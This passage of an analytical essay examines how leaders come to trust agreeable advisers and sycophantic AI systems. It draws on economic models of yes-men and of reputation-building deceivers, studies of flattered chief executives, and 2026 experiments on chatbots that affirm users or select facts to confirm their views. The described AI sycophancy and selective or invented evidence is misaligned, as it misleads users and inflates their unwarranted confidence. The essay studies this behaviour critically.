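If she follows the enthusiast, she will be right 85% of the time, because she will be right in the 70% of cases where the plan is good and in half of the remaining 30%. The sceptic doesn't help her, because she should go ahead whether he endorses the plan or rejects it. Even when he rejects it, the chance that it is good only falls from 70% to about 54%. If she asks him, she will be right 70% of the time, the same as if she had asked nobody.

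Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies Calvert's reasoning to foreign policy. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to danger in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. If the most hawkish member of a cabinet opposes sending a frigate, the minister deciding should probably not send it.

The enthusiast is useful only because he sometimes says no. If he endorsed every bad plan as well, following him would leave the minister right 70% of the time, and she would gain nothing by asking. The important figure for an AI system is therefore how often it objects to bad plans, however readily it endorses good ones. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, GPT 5.1 gave at least some hint of wrongdoing in more than half of the conflicts. If it treated ministers' plans the same way, a rational minister could have good reason to consult it, provided she noticed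 the hints. The danger is that she would treat its approval as strong evidence, even though such a system approves of many bad plans too.

Another reason for a leader to prefer a like-minded adviser is that he has less to gain by misleading her. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who must choose a point on a scale from 0 to 1 without knowing which point is best. She has one piece of evidence, which points either high or low, and each adviser has one of his own. An adviser's bias, b, is the distance between the point he would choose and the point she would choose if both knew the truth. He can report his evidence honestly or misreport it to pull her decision towards the point he prefers.

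Lying is risky for him, because a false report might move her further than he wants. If his report moves her decision by Δ, he tells the truth as long as

|b| ≤ Δ/2.

When the leader hears from one well-informed adviser, his report moves her by 1/4, so he is honest as long as his bias is no more than 1/8. If she also hears from a second, equally well-informed adviser, each report moves her by only 1/5, and the limit falls to 1/10. An adviser with a bias of 0.11 would therefore be honest if he were her only adviser, but unreliable if she also heard from a second.

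Suppose a leader can consult an expert, a less competent adviser who is closer to her politically, or both. If both advisers have small biases, she should consult both. If the expert's bias is somewhat larger, she should consult only the expert, because he will be honest only if he is her sole source. If his bias is larger still, she should consult only the less competent adviser. Migrow and colleagues suggest that this could explain why new leaders with very different politics dismiss even highly competent officials.

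They also consider an expert whose aims the leader does not know. As the leader becomes more confident that the expert shares her aims, she may move from consulting him alone to consulting both advisers. In the story of the minister and her system, by contrast, growing trust in one adviser pushes out the others. But the finding about the expert depends on an adviser who might lie for political reasons, whereas the minister's staff stopped coming because they were slow and disagreeable.

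In these models, an aligned adviser is valuable because he shares the leader's goals and so reports bad news honestly. Dewan and Squintani (2017), in *Leadership with Trustworthy Associates*, likewise find that trustworthy advice requires ideological closeness. A sycophantic AI system, by contrast, voices the leader's opinions without necessarily sharing her goals, and it may leave out bad news. A leader who takes agreement as a sign of shared goals, which is often reasonable with people, could be badly misled by such a system.

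Some theory favours choosing an adviser who disagrees. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) models advisers who want the same things as the decision maker but start with different beliefs. An adviser who disagrees with her works harder to find evidence, though he also discloses less of what he finds. On balance, she should choose someone who disagrees at least a little. This reason for choosing a dissenter may be weaker when the adviser is an AI system, which will do the research whether or not it disagrees.

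Evidence from real appointments is mixed. Migrow and colleagues cite Parsneau (2013), who found that US presidents put loyalty ahead of experience when they nominated sub-cabinet officials to high-priority departments. They also cite Krause and O'Connell (2019), who found that loyalty tends to displace policy expertise in top executive posts. But George W. Bush appointed both Colin Powell, who opposed the Iraq War, and Donald Rumsfeld, who supported it, and Barack Obama put a Republican in charge of transport. Loyalty to a president also includes a willingness to carry out policy, which matters for someone who runs a department but hardly matters for a chatbot.

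### Why subordinates conform

A leader can want honest advice and still fail to get it. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows how this can happen in a company that rewards workers based on their superiors' judgment. Suppose a minister asks an aide to estimate how much a merger would save, and nobody will ever learn the true figure. She cannot reward him for being right, but she can reward him for coming close to her own rough estimate.

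The reward works well if the aide does not know her estimate. Both are trying to estimate the same number, so his best guess at her estimate is the one he reaches through careful study. Suppose, however, that he learns she expects savings of 100 million, while he estimates 40 million from his study. He earns the most by reporting 100 million, so the reward that led him to do the study now also gives him a reason to conform, and his effort on the study is wasted.

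This harms the minister, who wanted an accurate figure. In Prendergast's model, the firm may drop incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest, and it tends to centralise decisions more than it otherwise would. So having yes-men is poor evidence that a leader likes them.

The theory faces at least two objections. First, if it fully explained yes-men, bosses would hide their opinions until they had their subordinates' reports. In *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson points out that bosses with yes-men usually make their views plain instead. He suggests that they may be displaying dominance, or that they answer to superiors who would think less of a boss whose own staff disagreed. In both cases the boss wants agreement to show to others rather than to use as advice. Second, the problem may be solvable. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive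 Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) prove that a well-designed contract can make a worker both put in the effort and report the truth.

A leader might turn to an AI system for more candid advice, since it has no salary or promotion to lose. But preference training works much like Prendergast's firm, with raters in the place of the boss. An aide adapts to a minister because she can end his career, while an AI system has already been adapted to its raters before she uses it. It may then respond to her as it did to them.

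Executives seem to reward people who agree with them. In *The Other Pathway to the Boardroom*, Westphal and Stern (2006) surveyed managers and chief executives at large American companies in the Forbes 500 to measure ingratiation, by which they meant flattering someone, agreeing with their opinions and doing them favours. Managers who ingratiated themselves with their chief executive were more likely to be appointed to the board of another company where the chief executive was already a director, because the chief executive was more likely to recommend them. Ingratiation helped managers who lacked the schooling and social connections of the corporate elite.

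This is better evidence of selection than the theories are, because an executive who recommends someone is choosing who to serve alongside. The chief executives may not have known what they were rewarding, though. Mays, in *Corporate Sweet Talk*, summarises later research by the same pair, who found that flattery won board seats only if its target did not recognise it as a bid for favour. Successful flatterers disguised it, for instance by asking for advice. The executives were apparently choosing people whose agreement seemed sincere. An AI system has no board seat to gain, so leaders have one less obvious reason to doubt that its agreement is sincere.

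Leaders who openly reward flattery can also damage their reputations. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) reports seven studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants. Observers who saw a leader grant favours to a flatterer often concluded that the leader had naively fallen for the flattery. That affected how competent and warm the leader seemed, how fair the organisation seemed, and how committed people felt to the leader. Leaders therefore have a reason to keep flatterers at a distance, or at least to appear to. But this damage depends on other people seeing what the leader does. A minister's whole department can see her promote a flatterer, but it may not see her keep returning to an agreeable chatbot.

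### What flattery does to chief executives

*Set up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) is the most detailed study of flattered leaders. In January 2001 the researchers surveyed the chief executives of 1,350 public American companies with sales above $100 million, leaving out anyone who had held the job for less than a year, and 572 replied. They then surveyed outside directors on these executives' boards and senior managers the executives had spoken to during the year, since both groups were in a position to flatter them, and received 3,135 replies. They followed the companies until 2007. The sample fell to 451 chief executives, mainly because the analysis required them to stay in the job for at least three years.

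To measure flattery, the survey asked colleagues how often in the past year they had slightly exaggerated the chief executive's insight into strategy when praising him or her, and how often they had claimed to share an opinion they did not completely share. On average, colleagues admitted to exaggerating their praise 3.6 times and overstating their agreement on strategy 3.3 times. The chief executives' counts of compliments from particular colleagues closely matched those colleagues' reports.

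Chief executives rated their own strategic judgment and leadership against those of their peers, on a scale from "well below average" to "perhaps the best", and colleagues rated them on the same scale. Overconfidence was the amount by which the self-rating exceeded the colleagues' average rating. The researchers measured strategic change over the next two years from company accounts, using shifts in spending on advertising, research and equipment, in overheads and debt, and in the range of markets the company served.

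Chief executives with higher social status received more flattery, especially from colleagues with lower status. Those who received more flattery were more overconfident. When their companies did worse than competitors, overconfident chief executives were less likely to change strategy, and the poor performance tended to continue. At companies that were doing badly, chief executives who received one standard deviation more flattery than average were 64% more likely to be dismissed.

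Flattery and overconfidence were reliably but modestly correlated (0.24), so differences in flattery account for only about 6% of the differences in overconfidence. The study did not assign flattery at random, and vanity could lead an executive both to attract praise and to cling to a failing plan. The results held when Park and colleagues controlled for a measure of narcissism, and when they controlled for earlier overconfidence in the 313 cases where they had the data. That makes it more plausible that flattery causes overconfidence, though an unmeasured trait could still explain part of the pattern.

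The study also checked whether powerful executives surround themselves with flatterers. High-status chief executives were no more likely than other chief executives to seek out low-status colleagues, who flattered them most, or to have such people appointed to their boards. People seem to have flattered them because of their position. This counts against the idea that leaders choose people who agree with them, although status is only a rough guide to who will flatter.

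The study also found that flattered chief executives heard about poor results, competitive threats and failures of implementation as often as others did, but acted on this information less. If the same is true of flattery from an AI system, the system could give a leader every relevant fact and still do harm through the praise that accompanies those facts.

The source of the praise also mattered. Favourable press coverage of a chief executive had no separate effect on strategy once the researchers took account of flattery from colleagues. They suggest that chief executives respect the judgment of other senior managers and directors more than that of journalists. Nobody knows whether a leader would treat an AI system's praise more like a colleague's or a newspaper's.

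This study is the best evidence that agreement can damage a leader's decisions, but the chief executives in it persisted with their own mistaken strategies. Their colleagues may have wanted board seats or better pay, but nothing in the study suggests that they used flattery to steer the executives toward a different strategy.

### Do leaders believe good news more readily?

Even a leader with frank advisers may give some of their advice more weight than the rest. Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested this in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, mainly at workshops that the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank held for officials and researchers. Of the 526 people eligible, 162 took part, mostly during coffee and lunch breaks. The policymakers among them were programme officers, evaluation specialists and mid-level staff from ministries.

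Participants first read about a development programme and spread probabilities over a range of possible effects. They then saw results from studies of the programme and did the same again. The researchers varied at random how large the reported effect was and how precisely the study had measured it. Someone who learns correctly from such a study moves from an old estimate μ to

μ + k(Y − μ),

where Y is the study's result and k depends on how precise the study is compared with what the person already knew. For a person biased towards good news, Vivalt and Coville replace Y with Y + γ, as if every result looked a little better than it was. Take an old estimate of 3, a k of 0.5 and a γ of 0.5. A result of 5 then raises the estimate by 1.25, while an equally surprising result of 1 lowers it by only 0.75. Without the bias, both would move it by 1.

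The participants gave more weight to good news and paid too little attention to how precise the evidence was. Together, these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than their evidence warranted, with a range of uncertainty 31% too narrow. As far as the study could tell, policymakers were no more biased than researchers or aid staff, but they began with higher expectations and more certainty, even though they knew less about the programmes.

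The tendency seems to be a common human one, and holding office does not obviously make it worse. The participants were not leaders, but Vivalt and Coville note that more senior policymakers often have no time to read research and may rely on briefings from people like the participants. A minister's information could therefore become slightly too optimistic before it reaches her, without anyone meaning to please her.

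People with more power did better in a larger experiment. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with Brazilian municipalities, whose mayors are directly elected and have considerable personal control over local policy. In one part, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then learn what a real study had found by giving up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, and they gave up more for larger studies.

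Participants who saw the findings moved their estimates towards them, though about a quarter did not change theirs. The study found little evidence that participants responded more to good news than to bad, or that they read the findings as confirming what they already believed.

The other part measured what mayors did. The researchers invited randomly chosen mayors from a group of 1,818 to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. Attending raised the chance that a mayor's municipality was sending such letters 15 to 24 months later by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32%. The mayors who came gave up time for information that nobody had tailored to their opinions, and some acted on it.

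The two studies' results differ on good news, possibly because of their methods. Vivalt and Coville recorded each person's full range of uncertainty, so they could calculate how far that person's beliefs should have moved. Hjort and colleagues did not, and they caution that their test for this bias had limited statistical precision. They could have missed a bias as small as the one in the workshops. The Brazilian evidence is stronger on the broader question of whether leaders want accurate information, because it comes from people who run governments and includes what they later did.

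The people in both studies could accept the findings without hurting their pride. The mayors had not staked their reputations on reminder letters, and an official who learned that a childhood programme had disappointing results abroad did not have to admit a mistake. A minister who asks about her own merger is in a different position, because bad news about the plan also reflects badly on her judgment. The chief executives were in a similar position when they heard bad news about their own strategies, and the more flattered they were, the less they tended to change them.

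## Why might a reasonable leader trust an adviser who agrees?

A leader who cannot check an adviser's answers can reasonably treat their agreement with her own opinion as evidence that they are good. She can therefore come to trust an agreeable adviser without being vain or giving extra weight to good news, as some policymakers do. But once she suspects that the adviser would agree with anything, the same reasoning gives her grounds to trust it less.

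### The inference from agreement

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) worked out this reasoning for the news in *Media Bias and Reputation*. In their example, a newspaper reports that scientists have produced cold fusion. A reader who thinks this very unlikely will sensibly conclude that the newspaper has poor information or has misjudged it. Inaccurate sources contradict the truth more often than accurate ones do, so someone who is fairly sure of the truth should expect inaccurate sources to contradict her more often too. She should therefore consider a source more likely to be accurate when it agrees with her.

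Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory assumes that readers care only about the truth. Psychologists have found that people rate studies of the death penalty as better done when the results support their own view. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that this finding fits a reasonable reader as well as it fits the common interpretation, that people enjoy having their beliefs confirmed.

Suppose that the defence minister has several yes-or-no questions and is 80% sure of her answer to each. She puts them to a new AI system. She thinks it equally likely that the system is accurate, meaning right 90% of the time, or a coin-flipper, right half the time. An accurate system agrees with her when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

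0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

Suppose a leader thinks an AI system is equally likely to be accurate or guessing at random. An accurate system would agree with her 74% of the time, and a guessing one half the time. A single agreement therefore raises the chance that the system is accurate from 50% to 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5), or about 60%, while a single disagreement would cut it to about 34%. Five agreements in a row raise it to about 88%. But if the system just repeats whatever she thinks, she has learned nothing about its accuracy from those five answers.

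The surer she is of her own answers, the more her trust in the system grows when it agrees. If she were only 50% sure, an accurate system would agree with her no more often than a coin-flipper, so she could learn nothing about its accuracy from its agreement. On the night of the collision in the strait, she has no firm view about the frigate, so the system can't gain more of her trust by agreeing with her. But she still trusts it more because of the five earlier agreements. Before them, she would have given its recommendation a 70% chance of being right on a question where she thought both answers equally likely. Now she gives it 85%. If the system can only echo her, its recommendation has a 50% chance of being right when she has no opinion to echo.

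### Why a track record may not expose a yes-man

The minister will eventually find out whether some of the answers were right. This helps less than one might expect. If her own judgements are right 80% of the time, a yes-man is right 80% of the time too. Suppose that it gets 8 out of 10 questions right. Compared with a coin-flipper, the evidence favours an accurate system by

(0.9⁸ × 0.1²) / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 4.4 to 1.

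The minister would conclude that the system is probably good, when its record matches hers only because it agrees with her. A minister with worse judgement would be less likely to make this mistake. If she were right only 6 times out of 10, a system that always agreed with her would be too, and the evidence would favour random guessing over good advice by about 18 to 1. The evidence starts to favour good advice when the minister's own success rate exceeds about 73%. A capable leader is therefore more likely to be fooled by a yes-man's score, although she also needs its advice less.

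Gentzkow and Shapiro are more hopeful about feedback. Their news outlets want a reputation for accuracy. Some are perfectly informed, while the rest are right with probability π and can misreport what they find. If the audience never learns the truth, an ordinary outlet gains by suppressing some of the findings that contradict its audience. In the most informative outcome of the model, the share that it suppresses is

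(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / (θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π),

where θ is how sure the audience is of its view. With θ at 0.8 and π at 0.9, as in the minister's example, the outlet hides about 23% of the contrary findings. It does this although the audience wants accurate news, and the result can leave everyone worse off. As the audience becomes more likely to learn the truth, the outlet slants its reports less, and beyond some point it reports honestly.

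Feedback works so well in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model because the best outlets are never wrong, so a single error shows that an outlet is not one of them. The minister expects even a good adviser to be wrong one time in ten, so she can excuse a few mistakes. The model also suggests that feedback will help least with the kind of question she asks. Gentzkow and Shapiro expect little bias in weather forecasts or sports predictions, and more in coverage of a foreign war, where the truth comes out late or never. Their evidence is partly anecdotal, but they note that local sports columnists do not excessively favour the home team in their predictions.

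The theory may also partly explain why raters in preference training favor answers they agree with. A rater who wants only accuracy but cannot check an answer still has a good reason to score it higher if it matches what she believes. If so, telling raters to reward accuracy would not remove this preference unless they could also find out which answers were accurate.

### What changes when the leader suspects a yes-man

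Suppose the minister also considers a third kind of system, a yes-man that always agrees with her. If she starts out thinking all three kinds are equally likely, one agreement slightly lowers the chance that the system is accurate, because an accurate system agrees 74% of the time and the average across the three is almost 75%. After five agreements, there is about an 80% chance that the system is a yes-man and only about an 18% chance that it is accurate.

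Even a slight suspicion that an adviser is a yes-man will eventually undermine a minister's trust if the adviser never disagrees. The table compares a minister who has not considered yes-men with one who starts by giving that possibility a 5% chance and splits the remaining 95% equally between the other two.

| Agreements in a row | Accurate, if she has not thought of yes-men | Accurate, if she starts with a 5% suspicion | Yes-man, if she starts with a 5% suspicion |
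|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 8% |
| 5 | 88% | 62% | 29% |
| 10 | 98% | 32% | 68% |

The suspicious minister trusts the system more at first, then less as it keeps agreeing with her, because an accurate adviser would have only about a 5% chance of agreeing with her ten times in a row.

Feedback is also far more useful to her if she looks at which answers were wrong as well as how many. The yes-man that got 8 out of 10 right made two mistakes, and she had made both of them too. An accurate system would share both mistakes only 1% of the time, and a yes-man is more than 200 times as likely as an accurate system to produce the full record.

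This protects her only against a system that always agrees. Suppose the system agrees nine times and disagrees once. She can now rule out a pure yes-man, and the remaining evidence favours an accurate system over a coin-flipper by about 18 to 1, so a single disagreement has restored nearly all of the system's credibility. The system in the minister's story did much the same by suggesting small changes in a few of its answers.

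A leader needs to know whether an AI adviser's objections were right. If she is wrong 20% of the time, a system that objects at random will be right in 20% of its objections, while an accurate system will be right in about 69% of them. Disagreement is good evidence of accuracy only if the objections prove correct more than 20% of the time, and she may have to wait years to find out.

### Which assumptions carry the result

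The most important assumption is that the adviser reaches its answer without knowing the minister's. She knows that her staff may repeat an opinion they have heard from her, but she might forget that an AI system can do the same, either because she thinks of it as a calculating machine or because she does not notice how much her question revealed about her opinion.

The questions must also be independent. If all five of her judgements depend on a single belief, such as that the neighbouring navy is weak, then five agreements may be little more evidence than one. The figures depend, too, on how bad she thinks the system could be. If she thought an inaccurate system would still be right 70% of the time, five agreements would raise her estimate of the chance that the system is accurate to only 71%.

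Finally, the leader has to assume that accuracy in one subject carries over to others, so that a system that is right about procurement is likely to be right about a naval crisis. This is often a fair assumption about people, but it is less safe for an AI system, whose abilities may vary widely between subjects.

### An adviser who builds trust in order to use it

Unlike the yes-man in these examples, the adviser in Sobel's theory of credibility has a reason to agree. In the model, as *Honestly Dishonest* describes it, a decision maker repeatedly hears from an adviser but cannot tell whether he is a friend, who wants what she wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The enemy would like to mislead her, but she will stop listening if she catches him, so he often does better by telling the truth and passing for a friend.

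In a simplified version with invented numbers, misleading the minister about the procurement offices is worth 1 to the enemy, and the influence he would lose is worth 10, so he gives her honest advice. Misleading her about the frigate is worth 30, so he lies. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, apply the theory to politics and expect partnerships to last until someone exploits the trust they have built. An adviser's good record on small matters should therefore not reassure the minister much, since an enemy would have one too.

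Later theories suggest the danger is worse in some ways. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note that exploiting trust usually destroys it in such models. But Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, consider advisers whose information is imperfect, so even honest ones are sometimes wrong. An opportunist can then mislead people repeatedly without their ever being certain of it. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, model an adviser that always wants the same response, such as a health agency that wants people to take precautions whether or not the risk is high. Once its reputation is very good, it recommends precautions every time, and people still comply.

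An adviser who shares a leader's aims may still mislead her. *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) describes such an adviser, who fears that the decision maker will think him biased. Recommending what a biased adviser would recommend harms his reputation even if he turns out to be right. A naval chief who believes that a frigate should sail might therefore advise against it to avoid seeming biased, so that the minister will listen to him on later questions. If he cares enough about his reputation, his advice conveys no information. An AI system that wanted to keep a leader's trust for good purposes could face a similar temptation to mislead her.

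The advisers in Sobel's theory all look ahead. A sycophantic system without a plan has no reason to be truthful while it builds a reputation, or to wait for an important question before misleading anyone. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect its advice to get worse as the stakes rise. But the theory's account of the leader still applies. She judges the adviser by its conduct because she cannot see its motives, and she carries that judgement over from small questions to large ones. Her trust would therefore help unintended steering as much as it would help an enemy's lie.

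But a system without a plan should be easier to catch. Sobel's enemy behaves well on minor questions, so the minister learns little by testing him on them. A merely sycophantic system has no reason to behave better on minor questions. She could ask it a question she knows the answer to, pretend to believe the opposite, and see whether it corrects her.

### What an agreeable system does to a rational user's beliefs

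Two formal studies from 2026 examine how someone who already takes a chatbot's information at face value forms beliefs from it. Both model a Bayesian user, who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes a chatbot that chooses examples that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were true, and a user who treats them as evidence from the real world. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 70% chance that a neighbouring state is bluffing. If the state is bluffing, 80% of reports would be reassuring, and if it is not, 20% would be. If there is a 70% chance that she tells the chatbot the state is bluffing and a 30% chance that she tells it the opposite, the chatbot gives her a reassuring report 62% of the time, which raises her confidence that the state is bluffing to about 90%. The other 38% of the time it gives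 her an alarming report, which lowers her confidence to about 37%. Her average confidence across these outcomes is still exactly 70%.

The same holds in every later round. Out of a hundred such ministers, about seventy would still end up almost sure the neighbour was bluffing and thirty almost sure it was not, whatever the truth was.

The researchers tested this idea on 557 people in an online guessing game. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, they stated a hypothesis, rated their confidence in it, and received another sequence from a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Someone who guessed "numbers that increase by 2" might see 8, 10, 12, which fits both that guess and the real rule.

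When the chatbot showed random even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. With the ordinary chatbot, 5.9% did, about the same as the 8.4% who found it when the researchers told the chatbot to confirm each guess. Participants' confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale with the ordinary chatbot and fell by 56.8 points with random even numbers. When the chatbot was told to validate participants and make them feel intelligent, 11.8% found the rule, so they did no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. The choice of examples may therefore have mattered more than flattery.

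The game took about five minutes and had nothing at stake, and more people dropped out when they received random sequences. It also measured confidence in a guess rather than trust in the chatbot. Still, it shows that valid examples can make people surer of a mistake. A minister who asked for precedents that supported her plan could receive a list of real ones and make the same error.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines how people become dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot. In its model, a user starts out undecided about a claim and voices an opinion in each round. The chatbot looks at two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. Some of the time it reports one of them at random. The rest of the time it says whatever will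 most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent something. It isn't designed to lead her to any particular belief. The user in this model never doubts the chatbot, but the paper also simulates one who does.

A user who takes every report as honest needs only twelve more reports on one side than on the other to become 99% sure. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became 99% sure of the false claim. With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened. It was significantly more common when a tenth of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, it happened half the time, and her final belief depended on the opinion she had voiced first.

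Chandra and colleagues then stopped the chatbot from inventing facts. False beliefs became less common, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot, because the sycophantic one could choose which fact to report. With two facts to choose from, it can find one supporting a mistaken opinion 64% of the time, while an impartial chatbot would report such a fact 40% of the time.

Warning the user also helped but didn't solve the problem. The informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how often from its replies, was much less likely to end up sure of the false claim. Sycophancy still made that outcome significantly more common when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher rates, she soon noticed and stopped believing the chatbot. She is therefore more at risk from a chatbot that flatters only some of the time, for the same reason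 that one objection could make the minister's system seem not to be a yes-man. Chandra and colleagues cite tests of older models in which the real rate of sycophancy was very roughly 50 to 70%.

A chatbot restricted to true facts misled an informed user more effectively than one that could invent them, probably because selective facts leave fewer signs of sycophancy. If a ministry bought a system that cites its sources and never makes anything up, the minister would have good reason to trust each statement, but less chance of noticing how the system had chosen what to include.

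Even the informed user has advantages that a real minister lacks. The user knows exactly how much each fact should count and how the chatbot chooses its replies, apart from how often it is sycophantic. On the other hand, the simulated user spends 100 rounds on one claim and has no other source of information, while a minister can ask her staff. A second AI system might help too, since Gentzkow and Shapiro found that competition between news outlets can reduce bias, though in their model adding outlets may make no difference if they all have the same owner.

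## What do experiments show about trust in agreeable AI?

In experiments, ordinary users trust an AI system that takes their side somewhat more than one that criticises them, but they trust it less when its agreement looks like flattery. This fits the theory that a leader should trust an adviser more when it agrees with her, until she suspects that it would agree with anything.

### How often AI systems side with their users

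The most widely quoted figure comes from a paper by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026. They compared 11 models' answers to 3,027 requests for personal advice with answers already given by a columnist or a forum member. Another model labelled each answer as clearly endorsing what the user had done or planned to do, clearly rejecting it, or doing neither. The researchers calculated the share of endorsements among the answers that took a clear side.

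Cheng and colleagues' abstract reports that AI systems affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, but this is a gap in percentage points. According to a table in their preprint, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models 77 to 94% of the time, with an average of about 87%. The gap is therefore 48 points, which matches the figure for these requests in the body of the published paper. A 49% relative increase would mean the models endorsed about 58% of the actions, but they endorsed more than twice as large a share as people did.

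Most answers took no clear side, and the rate excludes them. Across all the answers in the same table, people explicitly endorsed the user's action in about 12% and the models in about 25%. The models still endorsed it twice as often, but the gap shrinks to 13 points, and two of the models were no more likely than people to endorse it.

The models also took the author's side 51% of the time on 2,000 forum posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong. With unclear answers again excluded, they endorsed 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions. One of these was a plan to paste a former supervisor's signature onto some work. The rates for harmful actions ranged from 22% to 71% across the 11 models, all of which are now old.

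### Trust after a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues tested how agreeable replies affect people in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute, such as a row over announcing a pregnancy soon after a relative's miscarriage, then read a reply telling them they were in the right or in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

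After the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated their own conduct at about 5.2 on a seven-point scale from wrong to right, while those who had talked to a critical one rated theirs at about 4.2. The first group was also 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where people rated themselves 62% and 43% more in the right and were 28% and 21% less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

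The sycophantic chatbot may have had this effect partly because it rarely invited users to consider the other person's point of view. In the live chats, it did so in fewer than 10% of its replies.

Agreement raised participants' trust in the AI less than it raised their conviction. They rated the sycophantic AI 6 to 8% higher on competence and 6 to 9% higher on integrity. They also rated its answers 9 to 15% better, and in the live chats they were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

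These figures compare sycophantic AI with an AI that was far less agreeable than a normal product. In the live chats, the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The sycophantic one endorsed users about as often as commercial models did when the researchers gave them the same conversations. Even after eight rounds with the critical chatbot, people rated its competence and integrity less than half a point lower than the sycophantic one's, on a scale from 0 to 7.

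Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral chatbot because, they explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. They also had no group that thought about the quarrel without AI. The sycophantic AI may therefore have gained trust by agreeing, or the critical one may have lost it by condemning people.

One of the experiments also tested whether distrust of AI protects people from its influence. The researchers gave 801 participants the same kinds of reply but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Participants who were told it was an AI trusted it less and rated its integrity about a point lower, but the replies changed their view of the dispute just as much. A minister who says she does not really trust an AI system could therefore still be influenced by it.

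People who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly affected, and agreeing with people did not make an AI seem less objective to them. In their written comments, 7% of participants with the sycophantic AI volunteered that it was unbiased or objective, compared with 8% of those with the critical one.

### Decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann, whose sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their leanings, included the control group that the quarrel experiments lacked. In their study, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30. Participants divided money between a savings account and an investment fund, estimated a tax bill, decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger, or rated a policy that would raise both incomes and inflation. Many of the decisions affected their pay.

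Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. In the first, they decided without a chat. In the second, they first talked for about three minutes to a chatbot designed to resemble ordinary products. In the third, the chatbot was also instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

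To compare such different decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann measured each in standard deviations, the typical spread of choices among people who had no chat. Without a chat, people who leaned towards a higher answer ended up 1.03 standard deviations above those who leaned towards a lower one. The ordinary chatbot lowered the choices of the first group by 0.113 and raised those of the second by 0.103. It therefore changed the gap between them by

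−0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216.

That is about a fifth of the original gap, so people still largely followed their leanings. But the chatbot moved people away from those leanings even though, on average, 62% of the arguments it raised supported them.

The chatbot narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the effect was statistically clear in only some of them. Only one task, which asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed even marginal evidence that the chatbot widened the gap. The effect did not differ reliably between any one type of decision, whether moral, strategic, financial or subjective, and the others.

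Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, and most had expected the opposite. About 85% predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but only six experts predicted the full result, that the chatbot brings people together even though its sycophancy pushes them apart.

On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations, which suggests that it gave them information they lacked. Other explanations fit the data less well. If extra time to think were responsible, the effect should have been larger in tasks where people took longer, but it wasn't. If people were reacting against obvious flattery, the more sycophantic chatbot should have moved them further from their leanings, but it didn't.

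The more sycophantic chatbot hardly changed people's choices. It was 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that did not, about twice the difference for the ordinary chatbot. It narrowed the gap by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from having no chat. The extra sycophancy cancelled the benefit of the advice but did not make people's choices more extreme.

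Both chatbots made people more certain that they had chosen well. The more sycophantic one increased their certainty more, although it seems to have improved their accuracy less. If leaders respond in the same way, they may feel most certain after taking the less useful advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether their ordinary chatbot was less sycophantic than most. They sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and counted the arguments in the first replies. Every model favoured the user's leaning. About 65% were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the version with the extra instruction. Sycophancy had not risen significantly since 2024. The result therefore probably holds for most products on sale in spring 2026. It may not hold for an assistant that a ministry has tuned on the minister's own ratings,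 because that assistant could be closer to the more sycophantic version.

### How much agreement people want

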